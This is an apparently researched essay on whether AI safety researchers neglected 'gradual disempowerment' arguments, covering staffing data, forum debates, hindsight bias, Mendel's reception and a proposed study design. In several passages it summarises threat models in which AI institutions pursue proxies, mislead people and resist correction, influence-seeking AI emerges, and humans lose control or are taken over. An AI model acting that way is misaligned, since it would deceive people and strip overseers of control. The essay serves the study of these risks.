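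Texts from 2020 to 2022 that mention Christiano's post mostly link to it or describe it. The full-length arguments that gradual failure deserves serious concern came from people who developed their own versions, such as Critch and his co-authors, and later Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team. The 2025 paper cites Christiano's post as a predecessor, but its argument doesn't depend on the post.

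## Telling neglect from disagreement

Few people seem to have worked full-time on gradual failure before January 2025, and the field was still tiny later that year. If recognition came late in any of its four senses, the delay should be clearest in uptake. But researchers may also leave a problem alone because they have thought about it and expect other work to solve it, or because they can't find anything useful to do about it. Several people who responded to the 2025 paper gave reasons of both kinds.

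### Staff and money

The research group most closely tied to the idea is the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), which started in 2022 and led the work on "Gradual Disempowerment". In 2023, Kulveit's research on how language models interact had an estimated four full-time workers and about $300,000. It studied large systems of many AIs because most other research focused on a single dominant one. That topic is close to the concern behind the gradual stories, but how AI systems interact is a different question from how people lose control.

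Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, published on 27 September 2025, lists ACS at five full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time workers count as one). He estimated that the whole field grew from about 400 FTEs in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. The field nearly tripled while ACS gained perhaps one person, although the two ACS figures come from different counts and may not cover the same work.

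The research firm Arb estimates staff by line of research instead of by organisation. In its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the entry closest to gradual failure is *Aligning what?*, which covers attempts to align institutions, markets and cultures as well as individual AI systems. That entry lists Kulveit, but the 2025 paper itself comes under "Aligned to who?", which covers work on the variety of human values and communities. In the table below, the figures for organisations are McAleese's and those for lines of research are Arb's.

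| Work | FTEs in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| ACS | 5 | All its staff |
| Forethought | 8 | All its staff, on any topic |
| "Aligning what?" | 5–10 | One line of technical research |
| "Aligned to who?" | 5–15 | One line of technical research |
| Tests for scheming | 30–60 | One line of technical research |
| Tests for deception | 30–80 | One line of technical research |
| Technical AI safety | 620 | 68 active organisations |
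| Non-technical AI safety | 489 | 45 organisations |

Tests for scheming are a reasonable comparison, because many takeover stories are about scheming AI. These tests had three to twelve times as many people working on them as "Aligning what?" did.

These estimates are rough. Arb's researchers spent about two hours on each entry, and one reader found that another entry's list of outputs contained invented titles, apparently from a language model. More importantly, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* leaves out policy, strategy and "indirect risk", so it would probably miss an economist or political scientist studying gradual failure.

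McAleese has no category for gradual failure. He puts Krueger's group at Cambridge, with 15 FTEs, under the safety of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), although Krueger co-wrote the 2025 paper. Counting everyone at ACS, Forethought and Krueger's group would give only 28 FTEs out of about 1,100, or 2.5%, and even that would greatly overstate how much these groups work on gradual failure. Readers also told McAleese that he had missed many researchers outside organisations known for AI safety, but this affects his counts for every kind of risk.

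Money is harder to trace. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* aimed to show funders how much each line of research had already received, but says this "proves to be hard". A call from Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical AI safety across 21 research areas, but that total doesn't show how much could have gone to work on gradual failure.

Arb's lists of funders are more revealing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Open Philanthropy funded tests for scheming. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, funded "Aligning what?", as did Emmett Shear, who also works on it. An AI company has an obvious use for tests of whether its models scheme, but much less use for research suggesting that a model could work perfectly and still help erode people's influence.

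*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes a similar gap in multi-agent safety, a neighbouring field that studies what happens when many AI systems interact. As of September 2024, AI companies had published few or no papers on it, and the researchers who counted them didn't expect the companies to gain much more incentive to study it.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours responded quickly to the 2025 paper. Cody Fenwick wrote its problem profile of gradual disempowerment, and an audio version came out on 4 April 2025, about two months after the paper. Fenwick thought some people should probably focus on the problem, but was very uncertain how likely it was and guessed that more research to understand it would be most useful.

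80,000 Hours lists gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities", along with subjects such as space governance, while power-seeking AI is one of its "core problems". According to its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with only tens on many other risks. It doesn't name these risks, but the staff estimates above would put gradual disempowerment among them.

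Researchers were also studying some parts of the gradual story empirically in 2025. Arb lists Batu El and James Zou's study of misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences, and an index by Rachel Kim and colleagues that measures how much power different actors have to shape AI. But the index compares these actors with each other, while Kulveit and colleagues had asked for measures of how much influence people have compared with AI systems.

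### Agreeing without acting

Mowshowitz agreed strongly with the 2025 paper, but in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he found most of its proposed remedies inadequate. He argued that measuring human influence doesn't help unless someone can act on a bad result. A tax on revenue from AI is hard to design if nearly all income depends on AI in some way. Rules that require human oversight put humans, who are slow, in charge of decisions they don't understand, and competitors who avoid the rules will do better.

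Mowshowitz thought stopping the process would take even more coordination than preventing the AI systems from being built. A reader who found this convincing might sensibly join a campaign to slow AI down. McAleese's count includes 20 full-time equivalents at one such campaign, Pause AI, and nobody knows how many of them are there because of a gradual failure story.

Commenters on Kulveit's essay about how people avoid the argument had a simpler explanation. One thought most people set these threat models aside because they seem vague, while other threat models look more obviously real and more "shovel-ready". The commenter compared this to Kulveit's "flinch" but thought people were doing it consciously and would defend it. The commenter's remedy was to work through long, detailed examples of how events might unfold. The 2025 paper had mostly offered small examples of single mechanisms, so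 the commenter preferred Critch and Russell's paper.

Another commenter predicted that making the arguments 50% better would increase uptake only a little, whereas a strong recommendation from someone prestigious would suddenly convince many people. If this is right, uptake is poor evidence of the arguments' quality.

Some readers expected work on other problems to solve this one too. A commenter under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that "corrigible" AI, meaning AI that works as an extension of its user, would solve it. The commenter compared using such AI to having prosthetic legs rather than being carried in a sedan chair.

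A commenter under the forum version of the paper thought people would probably stay in control if three conditions held. AI systems would have to be honest enough with their makers, no powerful society could give them strong property rights before they were fully aligned, and the world would have to avoid a war that could destroy humanity. The commenter thought a failure of any of these would be catastrophic in many other scenarios too, so it might be better to work on them directly than to try something more "systemic". Someone who takes this advice is working at least partly on gradual disempowerment, but will appear in a staff count under alignment or international security.

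### Would solving alignment be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made the best-known objection in the comments under the 2025 paper. He doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could solve "single-single" alignment at little extra cost. Single-single alignment means making one AI system serve one person faithfully.

Greenblatt's argument relies on self-interest. Shareholders and directors want to keep their power. Before changing how they run a company, they can ask a capable AI adviser what will happen, and if the change would cause them to lose control, they will do something else. People can also let AI systems invest their money and represent their interests. Because good representation would be very cheap, people should be able to copy whatever strategies work for others and keep roughly the share of wealth they started with. None of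 this requires people to cooperate. Greenblatt still worried that some people would use AI to seize power from everyone else, but he regarded this as a separate problem that needed different remedies.

One of the paper's authors called this a good objection and agreed that solving alignment might be sufficient, but was unsure how hard it would be to avoid a race to the bottom. If coordination is easy, people might be fine, but if it is hard, they could walk into the trap knowingly. The author gave the example of a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI system for its own use. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others want it to put domestic interests first, so it gets a muddled set of instructions. Factions then compete to edit them, and the system ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently marginalized.

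Kulveit thought that Greenblatt overestimated how much control powerful people have even today. In Kulveit's view, prime ministers and chief executives often serve the institutions they nominally lead in return for status and money. He also questioned whether the advice would help. He imagined an AI adviser that tells its user that society is heading for gradual disempowerment and that only a massive reform of government can prevent it. The adviser then says it can't help destabilise the government, because that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

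Another commenter pointed out that people often ignore good advice. Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have warned him that price controls would harm the country. He introduced price controls anyway, and it isn't clear why excellent AI advisers would have changed his mind.

Krueger replied with a hypothetical competition between two teams of people and AI systems, in which only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks its AI for the same thing, provided that its people stay in charge. Krueger expected Team A to survive, with its people no longer in control.

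Greenblatt accepted this as a reasonable model but asked why both teams couldn't survive. He also thought that the corruption and coordination failures Krueger saw in today's world mostly transfer power wastefully from some people to others, not to machines. He conceded that everyone could, in principle, pursue power for themselves and all end up with almost nothing, but he didn't see a plausible way for this to happen and didn't think the paper had provided one.

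Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much a company or country loses by keeping people in charge, and how far it can fall behind its rivals and still survive. Krueger's model assumes that the loss is decisive. Greenblatt's argument holds only if the loss is small enough for cautious owners to keep most of what they have. Neither of them had measurements, so a reader in 2025 could reasonably have agreed with either.

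### A new risk or two familiar ones?

The essay "Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment", which its author called very rough notes after a couple of days with the paper, goes further than Greenblatt. It argues that gradual disempowerment is a useful way of looking at two already known risks, misaligned AI and the concentration of power among humans, but not an important risk in its own right.

The essay begins with the economy. If AI systems do all the work but earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition could push wages down to the cost of running the systems, because it is easy to make more computing power. Governments could also tax the AI systems' income at more than 50% and give the money to people. A few owners might become enormously rich, but humans would then still control the economy.

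People who still have money also decide which culture succeeds, even if machines produce all of it. Some will become addicted to harmful content, but others will visibly do better by avoiding it, and their children and neighbours can copy them. The essay acknowledges that this argument isn't conclusive.

The essay's most forceful argument is about the state. A world with aligned AI might have only dozens of people in charge of the leading countries and companies, and all of them could consult truthful, superintelligent advisers. It is hard to see why they would compete so fiercely, or drift so far culturally, that they all lost control. They are few enough to negotiate, and dealing with each other repeatedly makes it easier to sustain cooperation. The essay's author guessed that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solving alignment are about a tenth as likely as either extreme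 power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit's reply to Greenblatt also applies to this argument, because those few dozen leaders might be serving their institutions more than steering them. The author who had replied to Greenblatt about coordination also responded on power concentration, arguing that the slower events move, the harder it is to tell a power grab from an ordinary effort to grow and avoid falling behind. Starting a company or a political party could be either. But here the author partly concedes the essay's point, since a world in which a few ambitious people end up with everything is different from one in which nobody has any control.

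The essay also gives a practical reason to wait. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, so people need to prepare for it in advance. A gradual loss of influence would be easier to understand once it had begun, and by then people would have much better AI to help them deal with it. On this view, putting the problem off is a deliberate choice. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that people lose leverage as the process goes on. If so, people might understand the problem much better in ten years but be much less able to do anything about it.

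The essayist tried to construct the best version of the threat, imagining about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones selling slightly misaligned products to people who increasingly prefer not to hear the truth about them. They found this scenario more convincing than they had expected. They also thought researchers had understudied a related danger, in which many AI systems each seek a little power without coordinating. The same person can therefore reject most of an argument and still think part of it deserves more work.

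If the essay is right, some of the missing staff may be working under other headings. 80,000 Hours counts extreme power concentration as a core problem. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* reports that people who work on it disagree about what worries them. Some fear deliberate power grabs, while others fear processes that concentrate power without anyone aiming for it. Its author wishes the field better understood how much gradual disempowerment matters compared with power grabs, so it would be very hard to divide these people's time between the two.

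### Looking for reasons

A working test for whether researchers neglected an idea or rejected it is to look for the reasons they gave. Researchers who considered an idea and rejected it should have left written arguments that address its actual claim, while those who neglected it should have left few written reasons for setting it aside. The 2025 paper claims that aligned AI would not be enough, so arguments rejecting it should address that claim.

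According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen rejected a different argument from the one in the 2025 paper. Mowshowitz thought Cowen had assumed that humans would own and control every AI system, and that any threat would have to come from AI systems coordinating with each other. The paper doesn't depend on such coordination, and it explains how owners could lose control in practice. Cowen read the paper and replied respectfully, so he didn't ignore it. But if Mowshowitz is right, Cowen's response is not evidence that an expert considered the paper's argument and found it wrong. Mowshowitz strongly supports the paper, however, and Cowen might not accept his summary.

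Greenblatt's response is harder to classify because it changed during the discussion. In his first comment he said he hadn't read the paper in detail. When someone replied that it was sad to see readers reward opinions without arguments, Greenblatt agreed and downvoted his own comment. This part of the exchange resembles the quick dismissal Kulveit complained about, although Greenblatt had also linked to earlier arguments by Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher. In later comments he clearly addressed the paper's claim, explaining step by step why he expected people with aligned AI to keep their power.

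"Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment" is clearly disagreement rather than neglect, even if its main conclusion is wrong. It assumes for the sake of argument that alignment succeeds, which is the case the 2025 authors care about most, and gives separate reasons why people might keep control of the economy, culture and the state.

The test is biased because people who write long replies are unusual. The commenter who stopped reading after the executive summary also had reasons, which included expecting AI to progress faster and power to be more concentrated. They called these reasons "weakly held and weakly considered" and said they wouldn't normally have written them down. Most people who set the paper aside probably resemble this commenter more than Greenblatt, and their reasons weren't recorded.

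Objections from 2025 can't explain why so few people worked on the problem in 2022. The arguments by Christiano and Kosoy are better evidence, because they responded to an earlier post with a similar claim. Baumann's doubts about Part I in 2019 and the DeepMind researcher's preference for stories about explicit deception in 2022 also count as stated reasons. These show that some well-informed people had considered gradual failure and found it less pressing, but those people were few compared with the roughly 400 FTEs in the field in 2022.

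Greenblatt's objection also gives no reason to ignore Part I of Christiano's 2019 story, because Part I assumes that alignment has failed. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt should still want researchers to work on it, and some researchers do, usually without calling it gradual failure. Arb lists research on "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge claims they couldn't check alone. It also lists another 2 to 20 FTEs working on ways to supervise strong AI systems with weaker ones. Both address the measurement problem in Part I. If this work counts as uptake, many more people were working on Christiano's version of the idea than the figures for ACS suggest, while very few were working on the claim that aligned AI would not be enough.

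## Checking for hindsight and later reinterpretation

Anyone who now says that researchers neglected the early gradual stories already knows that the idea later got a name, a paper at a leading conference and a place on a university reading list. Knowing this can create an impression of delay in two ways. It can make people overestimate how obvious the idea was in 2019, which psychologists call hindsight bias. It can also lead them to reframe an older text by reading the 2025 argument into it, when the text argued for something else.

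### What people think they would have known

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a classic 1975 psychology paper, describes three experiments with students at Israeli universities. In the first, each student read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. For some students, the passage ended with a sentence that reported one of the outcomes as the true one. Fischhoff gave different groups different endings, so most of these students were told a false outcome.

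In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. On average, students who thought the British had won rated the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats 5.8 out of 7 for relevance. Those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

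The other two experiments are closer to the question of delay. Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, but the average rise was still 9.2 points. He then asked another 94 students to guess the answers of people who hadn't known the outcome. Students who knew it themselves guessed 8.7 points higher, on average, than students who didn't.

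No AI catastrophe has happened, so the outcome that could distort hindsight is the idea's later success. A researcher who knows that gradual disempowerment became an established topic may overestimate how convincing it looked to colleagues in 2019. Those colleagues' lack of interest then looks like neglect, although it may have been reasonable because the argument was still hard to assess. Krueger makes this kind of judgment when he complains that the AI safety community made "predictable" mistakes. He may be right, but the evidence that they were predictable has to come from what people wrote beforehand.

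Hindsight bias can also hide a delay. Fischhoff describes a related study from 1972, in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they tried to recall their estimates two weeks to six months after the trips, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Someone who now accepts gradual disempowerment could similarly remember having taken it seriously all along, which would make recognition seem earlier than it was.

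Hindsight bias is fairly small on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a similar average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions.

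FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. The successful attempt, from 2021, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. It had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

A bias of this size could make the 2019 argument look somewhat more obvious than it was, but it probably couldn't create the whole impression of neglect. It also can't explain the complaints that Critch and Krueger made in 2020, because the idea had not yet succeeded.

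*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) explains hindsight bias as a failure to realise how much an event has changed one's view of the world. This may be why trying to avoid the bias helps so little. Guilbault and colleagues found that it was about as large in studies that tried to reduce it as in other studies. Dated texts are therefore much more reliable than memories. For example, Kulveit's cautiously hopeful comment under Christiano's post in 2019 is a better record of how the argument looked then than anyone's memory of it now.

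### Forerunners and premature ideas

In the 1960s, the sociologist of science Robert K. Merton proposed a way to judge claims about forerunners. He used "rediscovery" only when two people had essentially the same idea. In an "anticipation", the earlier version overlaps with the later one but doesn't draw the same conclusions. In an "adumbration", the earlier writer only hints at the later idea and follows up almost none of its consequences.

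Merton criticised scholars who, once a new idea has appeared, search old texts for hints of it and treat a faint resemblance as the same idea. Someone who looks hard enough can find precursors to almost any idea. To show that an earlier text was neglected, one has to show that readers could have drawn the later conclusion from it without already knowing that conclusion.

In 1972, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent offered a different explanation for late recognition. He called a discovery "premature" if scientists couldn't connect its implications to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. His main example was Oswald Avery's evidence, published in 1944, that DNA carries hereditary information. Many biologists knew about it but couldn't do much with it, partly because they thought DNA was too monotonous a molecule to carry so much information. If Stent is right, recognition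 can be late even when nobody was careless.

Part I of Christiano's post doesn't fit this description well. Readers in 2019 connected it at once to markets and bureaucracies they knew, and Mowshowitz had difficulty with it because it seemed too similar to current events. The claim that people could lose control of a society full of obedient machines fits better. Much technical research at the time was about getting one AI system to do what one person or institution wanted, and it was not obvious what a researcher with that aim should do about an economy.

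An obvious objection to Stent is that people only call a discovery premature after it turns out to be right. He answered with examples from his own time, including reports of extrasensory perception, which he thought scientists could reasonably set aside because they couldn't connect them to anything else they knew. But scientists ignore false claims for the same reason, so prematurity is a weak argument for the gradual stories. An idea may have been hard to connect to existing work without deserving more attention.

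### Mendel's thirty-five years

The best-known case of delayed recognition in science is Gregor Mendel's work on peas, though historians disagree about whether its recognition was really delayed. Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno, Czech Republic), presented his results in 1865 and published them in 1866. In the traditional account, he discovered the laws of heredity, but nobody understood this until 1900, when the botanists Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each rediscovered them. Heimans (1969) still asked why Mendel's voice had been "one crying in the wilderness". Moore, in *The “Rediscovery” of Mendel’s Work*, quotes two biologists who wrote as late as 2000 that Mendel's report had fallen "on deaf ears".

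In 1979, two scholars separately challenged this account. The historian Robert Olby argued in "Mendel no Mendelian?" that Mendel was studying hybrids, including whether they could become new species. He also argued that Mendel lacked a basic idea of later genetics, that a plant carries two copies of each hereditary factor. Mendel wrote a pure-breeding pea as A, where a geneticist would write AA.

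Brannigan argued in *The Reification of Mendel* that scientists gave Mendel's paper a new meaning in 1900 because it had become useful to them. In his view, they had not ignored it in the 1860s and did not simply rediscover it in 1900. De Vries, Correns and Tschermak were all concerned about who had made the discovery first. The English biologist William Bateson was also arguing with the biometricians, who studied inheritance statistically, about how species vary. Moore also thinks a priority dispute between de Vries and Correns led researchers to read importance into the paper. Correns had a good reason to stress how closely Mendel's results matched the new ones, because if Mendel had made the discovery first, de Vries could not claim to have done so.

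Mendel's stated aim supports this reading. He wanted to find "a generally valid law for the formation and development of hybrids" (quoted in Mueller Wille 2018). After his pea experiments, he worked for about seven years mainly on hawkweeds, some of whose hybrids breed true instead of producing mixed offspring. Plant breeders already knew of many crosses that didn't behave like Mendel's peas, so his contemporaries had little reason to see his pea results as a general law of heredity.

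However, Mueller Wille also reports that, with some exceptions, Mendel's paper went unnoticed until 1900. If it was an ordinary study of hybrids, other hybrid researchers should have used it, but few did. The 1866 text also gives the famous ratios, so anyone could have repeated the crosses and checked them, whatever Mendel was trying to find out. In 1992, Daniel Hartl and Vítězslav Orel defended the older view that Mendel understood what his results meant for heredity.

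Most plausibly, botanists did neglect Mendel's paper for 35 years, but it was a study of hybrids with some surprising regularities, not a finished theory of genetics. We likewise need to compare the argument in Christiano's post with the later one before asking how long readers took to accept it.

### Part I and the 2025 paper compared

Only Part I of *What failure looks like* describes a plainly gradual failure, so it is the part to compare with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

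| | Part I (2019) | "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) | Shared or new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What drives the loss of influence** | AI makes measurable goals much easier to pursue than the goals people care about | The economy, culture and the state no longer need people | New |
| **Whether alignment has failed** | Yes | Not necessarily | New |
| **What institutions do** | They pursue proxies, then mislead people and resist correction | They served people partly because they depended on them, and each can now make the others worse | Partly shared |
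| **Why people don't stop it** | Competition, rising wealth and no clear moment of crisis | The same, and people also lose the leverage they would need | Mostly shared |
| **How it ends** | People can't steer society, and their values are one weak force among many | The same, possibly followed by a lack of basic necessities or extinction | Partly shared |

Kulveit and colleagues divide their argument into six claims, which makes it easier to see where it overlaps with Christiano's Part I. The first three, about society's dependence on human labour and thought, have no counterpart there. Christiano describes human reasoning becoming too weak to compete, but he doesn't say that institutions served people *because* they needed them.

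The fourth claim is that AI systems may follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. This is very close to Part I, in which machine learning amplifies tendencies that already favour easily measured goals. The fifth is that trouble in one system spreads to others. Christiano gives an example, corporations that capture their regulators, but no general argument. The sixth, that people end up unable to influence outcomes, appears in both.

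One way to test the difference is to imagine that researchers solve the measurement problem, so that an AI system can pursue whatever its owner wants, however hard that is to measure. Most of Part I would not happen, because nobody would have to rely on proxies. The 2025 argument would hardly change, because employers would still prefer machines to workers and governments would still depend less on taxing people's wages.

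The two texts also differ on armies. In Christiano's quieter variant of Part II, the danger is that machines ignore military orders. Kulveit and colleagues worry about machines that obey them. Human soldiers and police can refuse to act against the population they come from, which limits what a government can do. An automated army that obeyed perfectly would remove that limit. Solving alignment would prevent the danger Christiano describes but could make this second one worse.

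The 2025 paper also lists ways to measure human influence, limit the influence of AI, strengthen human control and study how whole societies can stay aligned with people, although Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Christiano gave no comparable list. The closest he came was saying that people might need a large and expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines. A researcher who fully agreed with him in 2019 could therefore have had trouble turning Part I into a project, except by working on alignment.

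Early readers of the 2019 post can't have neglected a mechanism that the post didn't describe. If they were slow to respond to Part I, they were slow to respond to the measurement problem, which many of them were already working on as part of alignment.

### Evidence that some readers saw more

The two texts partly overlap. In Part II, Christiano writes that influence-seeking could arise inside one computer or across "a whole economy of interacting agents", and that engineers could produce it by repeatedly adjusting an automated company to improve its performance. This mechanism differs from the 2025 one because it concerns systems that come to seek influence, but it still treats an economy as something that can develop harmful tendencies nobody chose.

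Zack Davis took a similar view of Part I in his review nomination. For him, the question was "how humane-aligned does the system remain" before its values become fixed, and by "the system" he meant the whole economy. So at least one careful reader got close to the later argument about four years before the 2025 paper, although he was also drawing on Christiano's 2013 essay.

Other early readers mostly understood Part I as Christiano had presented it. The 2020 survey, DeepMind's classification and Ngo's course all treated it as a story about AI systems with the wrong goals. This reading does not suggest that aligned AI would be dangerous too.

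That idea appeared on the forums before the 2025 paper, in posts that link to Christiano's. One from January 2024 is about a plan to "Align Economy". Another, from February 2024, has "alignment is not the solution" in its title, and a third, "Alignment Is Not All You Need", came out on 2 January 2025. By the middle of 2025 they had 24, 13 and 43 points, compared with 131 for Kulveit's essay on shell games. These scores fit the view that the newer claim got little attention until 2025, and they are better evidence of this than anything in the reception of Christiano's post, though titles are a poor guide to what a post argues and well-known writers attract more votes.

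### How separate texts become one tradition

Kulveit and colleagues make the 2019 post look slightly more like their own paper than it is. In their related work section, they say Christiano argues that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, then quote his opening summary, in which influence-seeking patterns "cause sudden breakdowns". But Christiano rejected only the stereotype of a single malicious system, and the scenario in Part II of his post also ends suddenly.

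The rest of the paper relies on Christiano much less than this suggests. Elsewhere, Kulveit and colleagues cite his post for the point that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. In their conclusion, they say they are generalising earlier work on single systems, and give as examples a 2018 economics paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz and a 2023 paper on machines and culture. These two papers are probably closer precursors of the central mechanism than Part I is. Korinek and Stiglitz had already considered whether AI could compete so strongly with human labour that people couldn't afford necessities or defend their property.

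The recent EA Forum essay on the preconditions of gradual disempowerment simplifies this history further. Its author is fairly new to AI safety and developed the argument from recent writing on the subject. The essay presents the 2025 paper as support for Christiano's prediction, then turns to a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that builds on the 2025 one. This is a sensible introduction, since the essay is about whether institutions are healthy enough now for the 2025 model to apply, not about the history. But a newcomer who learned the history from it would see one argument developing over seven years, and might wonder why the field took so long to follow up on Christiano.

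Kulveit had read and discussed Christiano's 2019 post within a year or so of its publication, so later readers did not invent the connection between it and the 2025 text. This differs from the link between Mendel and the botanists of 1900, who each claimed to have found his law independently. In Merton's terms, Part I of the post is an anticipation, because it overlaps with the 2025 argument in several places but doesn't draw that argument's main conclusion, that alignment would not be enough.

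### Choosing a starting date

The length of the delay also depends on which text is counted as the first, and there are many older candidates. Samuel Butler warned in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 that people were becoming more subservient to machines every day, and would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1948 that automation could leave the average person with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. His remark is closer than Part I to the 2025 paper's economic argument.

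In 2002, Bostrom described how evolutionary pressures could slowly erode human values. Like Christiano, he used the word "whimper". He noted that this might take a long time, but choices made soon could decide whether it happened. In 2004, he imagined competition producing a highly efficient civilisation with no conscious beings left to enjoy it. In 2016, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote about automated companies that trade among themselves until they form a self-sufficient part of the economy.

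Recognition took more than 160 years counting from Butler, about 76 from Wiener, almost 23 from Bostrom's first paper, nearly nine from Alexander and just under six from Christiano. Butler's letter contains at most a hint of the idea, since he had no account of how an economy or a state would come to work without people. Few, if any, of the people Krueger complains about were studying AI safety in 2002, so the longer delays can't be their fault.

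March 2019 is a reasonable starting date for the broad idea that people could lose influence step by step, because Christiano presented it then to the community whose response is in dispute. It is a poor starting date for the narrower claim about aligned AI. June 2020 is better for that claim, because Critch and Krueger's agenda from that month describes an economy in which people have nothing left to bargain with. The delay would then be about four and a half years, and we would need to trace responses to their agenda over that period.

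## Designing a study that could settle the question

Most of the existing evidence concerns one famous post or a few people who wrote down their reasons. Researchers would have to measure how the whole idea was received over time to tell whether recognition came late, stayed steady, or came early, faded and revived. They could take a random sample of writing about AI threat models from each of three periods (March 2019 to 2021, 2022 to January 2025, and February 2025 onwards) to see how common gradual failure was as a subject. They could also take a fixed group of posts from 2019 to 2021 and track their votes and links each year. A repeat survey and a memory test would add evidence about belief.

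### Thresholds before data

Researchers should preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses, measures and decision rules before collecting any data. Otherwise they may adjust an analysis without noticing until it gives the answer they expected, as Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018) warn in *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*.

Preregistration doesn't guarantee better results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration prize or badge with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. Anyone who designs a study of this question now also knows that Christiano's post won the 2019 review and that links to it peaked in 2022, and could set thresholds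 to fit those facts. The decision rules should therefore apply only to data that nobody has examined yet, and it would help if someone who thinks the idea was neglected and someone who doubts it agreed on the rules.

The main measure would be the share of threat-model texts that discuss gradual failure beyond a passing mention. A sensible threshold for a meaningful change is a doubling or halving of that share. If it starts at 10%, a rise to 20% or a fall to 5% would meet the threshold, but a rise to 12% would be little evidence that the field had been neglecting gradual failure. The 10% is an assumption, which researchers could replace with an estimate from a small pilot on texts outside the sample.

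Steady recognition needs positive evidence too. Failing to find a change doesn't show that nothing changed, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest effect worth caring about in advance and then testing whether the data rule out anything larger. With a starting share of 10%, the rules could be:

- **Steady**: the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +10 percentage points, even if the change is clearly not zero.
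- **Rise or fall**: the result is not steady, and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.
- **Undecided**: neither condition holds.

Suppose researchers code 200 texts from each of two periods, and the number about gradual failure rises from 20 to 32. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.6 to 12.6 percentage points, and the 90% interval from 0.5 to 11.5. The 95% interval includes both no change and a doubling, so the result is inconclusive.

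### Choosing posts without using later fame

The fixed group should contain every post on AI threat models from 2019 to 2021 that passed a karma cut-off at the time. If researchers instead chose the posts people remember today, they would mostly find ideas that gained recognition. To judge whether six years is a long time for an idea to gain recognition, they also need ideas that haven't yet done so.

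"Thoughts on Human Models", a 2019 post about the risks of building AI systems that model people, might be one of these. In the comments under *2019 Review*, one reader was surprised that it had ranked so low, and considered it one of the five or so most important posts of the previous five years for AI safety researchers. One of its authors had been promoting the idea for a few years and guessed that it hadn't spread because he had no alternative plan to offer. Gradual failure stories may have struggled to spread for the same reason, and a study that left out such posts could mistake a common problem for one specific to gradual failure stories.

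The cut-off should use a post's karma three months after publication rather than its karma today, because voting never closes. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of many web pages, and an archived forum page normally shows the post's karma on that day. The page may also show the scores of later posts that link to the post. A stored copy of *2019 Review*, for example, lists seven later posts and comments with their dates and scores. The copies won't all be from exactly three months after publication, but this may not matter much if most votes come early, as they did for the EA Forum version of the 2025 paper.

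Some posts will have no early copy, probably the more obscure ones. Researchers should report how many posts this affects and check whether including them at their current score changes the result. Since the number of voters also changed, a relative cut-off, such as the top quarter of AI posts from each three-month period, would be fairer than a fixed number of points.

Each gradual post then needs a matching takeover post from the same site and the same few months, by an author with similar karma. Few authors have karma similar to Christiano's, so the study should report results with and without his posts.

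To find the texts, coders should screen all posts about AI risk rather than search for "gradual disempowerment." That search would find almost nothing before 2025, so it would make recognition look late even if it wasn't.

### Coding without dates

The coders should see each text without its date, author, karma or comments. Researchers would also have to mask clues such as the names of AI models and replace "gradual disempowerment" with a neutral phrase. Some coders will still guess when a text appeared, so all of them should write down their guesses at the end. If the guesses are much better than chance, the researchers can't claim that the coding was blind.

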